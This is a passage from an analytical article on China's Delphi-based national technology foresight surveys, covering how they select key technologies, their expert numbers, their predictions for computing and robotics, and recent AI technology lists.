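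In an invented example, the need might be a secure energy supply, and the task might be to burn coal more cleanly. The technology might then be a new type of turbine, and the priority might be a trial plant within five years. An official who wanted to cut the turbine's budget could see which task the cut would harm. The chain is less useful for ruling technologies out, because a panel can connect almost anything to a need as broad as energy security. The choice was also limited to the nine fields in the survey, which the paper acknowledges as a weakness.

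According to the same paper, China's 11th science and technology plan adopted some of the results. The plan period began in 2006, a year before the ministry compiled the roadmap, so the planners probably worked from the survey results or an early draft.

### From 10,000 candidates to 100

The fifth forecast had three stages: an evaluation of China's current technological level, a foresight survey and a selection of key technologies. Mu gives the number of technologies left after each cut:

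| Step | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Collecting candidates | More than 10,000 |
| First selection | 2,087 |
| Adjustment | 1,737 |
| Measurement and selection | 428 |
| Key technologies by field | 280 |
| National key technologies | 100 |

Yuan (2022) gives 2,035 technologies for the exercise, which may reflect a count taken between the first selection and the adjustment.

The number of different people who took part in the fifth forecast may have been well below the reported 31,000. Wenhui Daily reports that 31,000 experts completed 116,000 questionnaires, and that the fourth forecast had a tenth as many experts. But Chen counts more than 30,000 "person-times" (人次), a unit that counts someone twice if they take part twice. The comparison with the fourth forecast suggests that Chen's unit is the right one. That forecast had about 1,400 experts, or 2,800 if each is counted in both rounds, which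 is close to a tenth of 31,000.

Experts returned fewer than four questionnaires per participation on average. If one questionnaire covered one technology, each expert rated only a few technologies, probably ones close to their own work, whereas a typical respondent in the 2004–2005 survey rated about two-thirds of a whole field. The newer survey would therefore have drawn on more specialist knowledge but less breadth from each respondent. It would also have collected fewer answers per technology. The 116,000 questionnaires come to between 55 and 70 per technology over the whole survey, compared with 107 in the second round alone of the earlier one.

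Besides questions familiar from the earlier surveys, the Delphi questionnaire asked who should pay for each technology and how much existing patents would restrict it. The field groups then set a target for each technology, either catching up with other countries or getting ahead of them. Mu shows the results for eight technologies from one field, identified only by code numbers. The three meant to get ahead had the highest scores for research level (78 to 90, against 68 to 76 for the others) and the lowest for patent restrictions. They were also the three least important of the eight. In this small sample, the targets followed China's existing strengths more closely than the technologies' importance.

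For the national list, expert panels required a key technology to be at the frontier of science or global competition, offer China a chance to lead, bring large benefits and be achievable within ten years. A technology could meet the benefit requirement through its economic value, with thresholds of 30, 50 or 100 billion yuan, or its social benefit, with thresholds of 100 million, 500 million or one billion (presumably people), or by improving water, air or damaged ecosystems.

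The final 100 consisted of 40 "major breakthrough" and 60 "major benefit" technologies. Chen reports that the researchers expected 30 of them to be worth 100 billion yuan and 53 to be worth 50 billion. Such figures can be based on rough comparisons. For example, Wang Hongguang of CASTED told the conference covered by Wenhui Daily that sport would become a 5-trillion-yuan industry, an estimate based on a comparison of Chinese and US incomes.

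The organisers also looked for technologies that a consensus method might miss. They defined a "non-consensus" technology as one that only a few countries or scientists were working on and that most experts did not yet accept. Their examples were synthetic life, controlling the ageing of cells and everyday use of hydrogen energy. They separately listed disruptive technologies that could change the existing economic or scientific order, including cancer vaccines and "super batteries".

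### A late list and three missing reports

Mu's timetable for the exercise ended in October 2015, but in May 2016 Wang still described choosing the 100 technologies as a future step. The State Council issued the science plan for the 13th Five-Year period on 28 July, and Chen's article on the 100 technologies appeared five days later. The planners could have used the list of 280, and they may have seen drafts of the final list of 100, but that list was probably finished too late to affect the plan much.

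The ministry planned three reports, which Mu lists as covering China's technological competitiveness, technology foresight and national critical technologies. The foresight report would be the most direct successor to the 2003 and 2004 volumes. It is unclear whether the ministry published any of the three. Neither Mu, writing in June 2017, nor Yuan's 2022 history of the exercises gives a publisher or date, and Chen describes the results without mentioning a book.

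### China at 68.4 against 100

The evaluation stage produced the forecast's best-known figure. If the United States stood at 100, China's overall technological level was about 68.4. The researchers also sorted technologies into three groups:

| China's position | Technologies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | 195 | 17% |
| Level | 355 | 31% |
| Following | 599 | 52% |

These numbers come from Mu and add up to 1,149 technologies. Chen says experts assessed 1,426 but doesn't give shares. Wang's figures were 30 percent level and 54 percent following, which leaves 16 percent leading, although in the newspaper they describe China's "research teams", not its technologies. Mu's smaller total may come from an earlier stage of the work or leave out technologies that too few experts could judge, but the shares hardly change in either case.

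The accounts also disagree on whether the forecast had 13 or 14 fields, probably because they group the fields differently. Mu lists 13, counting resources and environment as one field. Chen discusses the two separately, and splitting them in Mu's list gives 14.

The 68.4 is harder to reconcile with the three groups. Leading and level technologies make up 48 percent of the total. If "level" means level with the United States and each of these technologies scores 100, the other 52 percent would have to average only about 39 to produce an overall figure of 68.4. Scoring the leading technologies above 100 would lower that average further. It seems more likely that "level" meant being among a group of strong countries, or that the researchers calculated the two results differently. Neither Mu nor the newspapers explain the formula, so 68.4 is best read as a rough expert judgement despite its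 apparent precision.

In the two published volumes of the fourth forecast, respondents placed China level or ahead on 21 of 483 topics, or 4 percent. A decade later the share was 48 percent. Part of the increase may come from differences in the technologies, fields and answer categories, so the two percentages cannot measure how fast China progressed. Mu reports the later forecast's conclusion that the gap had generally narrowed since 2006. The evaluation also found that China was behind the United States, Japan and Germany in turning basic research into advanced technology.

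### Supercomputers, robots and the missing AI

Chen's article has the fullest public account of what the fifth forecast predicted for computing. The most precise prediction it reports is that China's fastest supercomputer would be ten times as fast within ten years. The article gives the future speed as 100 trillion operations per second, but this is a misprint, because the existing machine, Sunway TaihuLight, could already perform about 100 quadrillion. Ten times that is a quintillion (10^18) operations per second, known as exascale, which is 10,000 times the printed figure.

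The other predictions for computing and intelligent technologies included:

- robots as common as the internet within ten years, in factories, services, medicine and defence;
- Chinese industrial robots that would match advanced international products within five years;
- 5G and new forms of Wi-Fi connecting cars, homes and cities;
- internet access through street lighting;
- major advances in smart vehicles;
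- research into direct connections between brains and computers.

The prediction's ten-year period ends in 2026. In 2021, supercomputing specialists outside China reported that two Chinese machines had already reached exascale, but their operators did not enter them in that year's TOP500 ranking. The prediction therefore seems to have come true early, though without the public measurement that had confirmed TaihuLight's speed.

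Taken literally, the prediction for robots has failed, because robots are still far less common than the internet. The forecasts for smart vehicles and brain–computer connections are too vague to test, because the article sets no threshold for "major advances" and says only that scientists would explore connections between brains and computers.

The article never uses the term "artificial intelligence". AI could be among the 100 key technologies, because Chen names only some of them and no complete public list is known. But AI is also absent from the examples of disruptive and non-consensus technologies, where a general method with uncertain prospects might have belonged. The article does describe uses of AI, such as robots, smart vehicles, "smart medicine" and intelligent care for old people. Organising a forecast by field encourages this focus on applications, since medical experts propose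 medical systems and transport experts propose vehicles. The 2003 volume had a similar gap.

### The sixth forecast and the 15th Five-Year Plan

Little is public about the sixth forecast beyond its organisation. Yuan's 2022 slides date it to "2018–2000", probably a misprint for 2018–2020, because the forecast was meant to inform the 14th Five-Year Plan for 2021–2025. It covered "16+1" fields, which the slides do not name. The science ministry headed the leading group, whose members came from ten other government departments, including finance, industry and health, and from three national science and engineering organisations.

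This wider membership could make the results more useful, because departments that helped choose a technology have more reason to support it later. It could also bring bargaining over priorities into the forecast. The published results that would show which happened are missing, as are any findings about AI.

It is unknown whether the ministry ran a seventh forecast for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). In March 2026, science minister Yin Hejun said that China would speed up its efforts towards technological self-reliance in that period (Li, 2026, *China to accelerate push for tech self-reliance in new five-year plan*). That goal requires choosing which technologies to develop at home, but it does not show that the ministry used a new survey to choose them. *Navigating Expert-AI Synergy in Technology Foresight* (Yuan, 2025), the latest detailed account of CASTED's methods, mentions no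 seventh forecast.

The 2025 slides show that the core method has changed little. Most of the questions in their Delphi questionnaire were already in the survey that began in 2002, though one about quality of life is new.

Yuan gives five criteria for critical technologies:

- **Importance:** the technology is crucial to the economy and national security.
- **Universality:** many industries can use it.
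- **Driving force:** it helps other technologies to advance.
- **Practicality:** it can come into use within 5 to 10 years, work with other technologies and meet market demand.
- **Dynamic updates:** the government revises the list as its goals, its capabilities and international competition change.

The second and third criteria favour general-purpose technologies such as AI, which are valuable in many fields. The fourth disfavours research with distant or uncertain benefits, including much of what the fifth forecast called non-consensus technology. CASTED has also been studying how other countries choose key technologies. *History, Practice, and Insights of U.S. Technology Foresight* (Yao, Zhong and Yuan, 2025) examines two recent selections of critical technologies by the US federal government, which has no centralised system for choosing them.

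AI now has a larger place in CASTED's work, both as a subject and as a tool. Yuan shows how patents and papers can be used to find active research areas, with a chart in which AI makes up 22.8 percent of the total, just behind biology and health at 24.0 percent. A second chart divides the AI share into 11 groups. The percentages in the two charts are consistent with a set of 263 research areas, 60 of them in AI, including nine in smart healthcare and eight each in robotics and deep learning. The AI category is broad enough to include blockchain and satellite image analysis. These charts are the nearest thing to a public AI result from CASTED, but they illustrate a method rather than report a national forecast.

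AI could scan publications for early signs of new topics, simulate the effects of different technologies and estimate demand. Yuan would still leave the judgement of new technologies to experts, and finds it "almost unimaginable" to rely on quantitative methods alone. One reason is that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a bad choice if nobody can explain why a model recommended it. Yuan also warns that large datasets contain misleading signals, so more data does not necessarily improve a forecast.

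### The Academy of Engineering's lists

The most detailed recent Chinese list of AI technologies comes from a different body, the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which released it on 31 July 2025. China Daily's *Chinese Academy of Engineering unveils list of key emerging AI technologies* (2025) describes its three parts. The first has 163 technologies in information engineering, including 6G communication, large AI models that handle several kinds of data, and "super general-purpose agents". The second has 122 for changing traditional industries and combining disciplines, such as AI-assisted drug design. The third has 12 topics close to daily life, including embodied intelligence, which means AI in robots and other physical machines.

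The academy expects these technologies to become centres of AI development within 5 to 10 years. A list of nearly 300 is too long to set spending priorities by itself. Yu Shaohua, a member of the academy, said it was meant to inform the public and serve as a reference for AI development plans. The newspaper's account includes no ratings of importance or of China's position, so the list cannot be compared directly with the ministry's surveys.

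The academy's study of engineering technologies to 2040, run with the National Natural Science Foundation of China, is closer to the ministry's approach. *中国工程科技2040技术预见方法体系及其应用* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study's organisers listed more than 900 technologies in 11 fields, held two Delphi rounds and chose 110 core technologies. They also built a computer system to support the experts with data analysis, much as Yuan recommends for CASTED.
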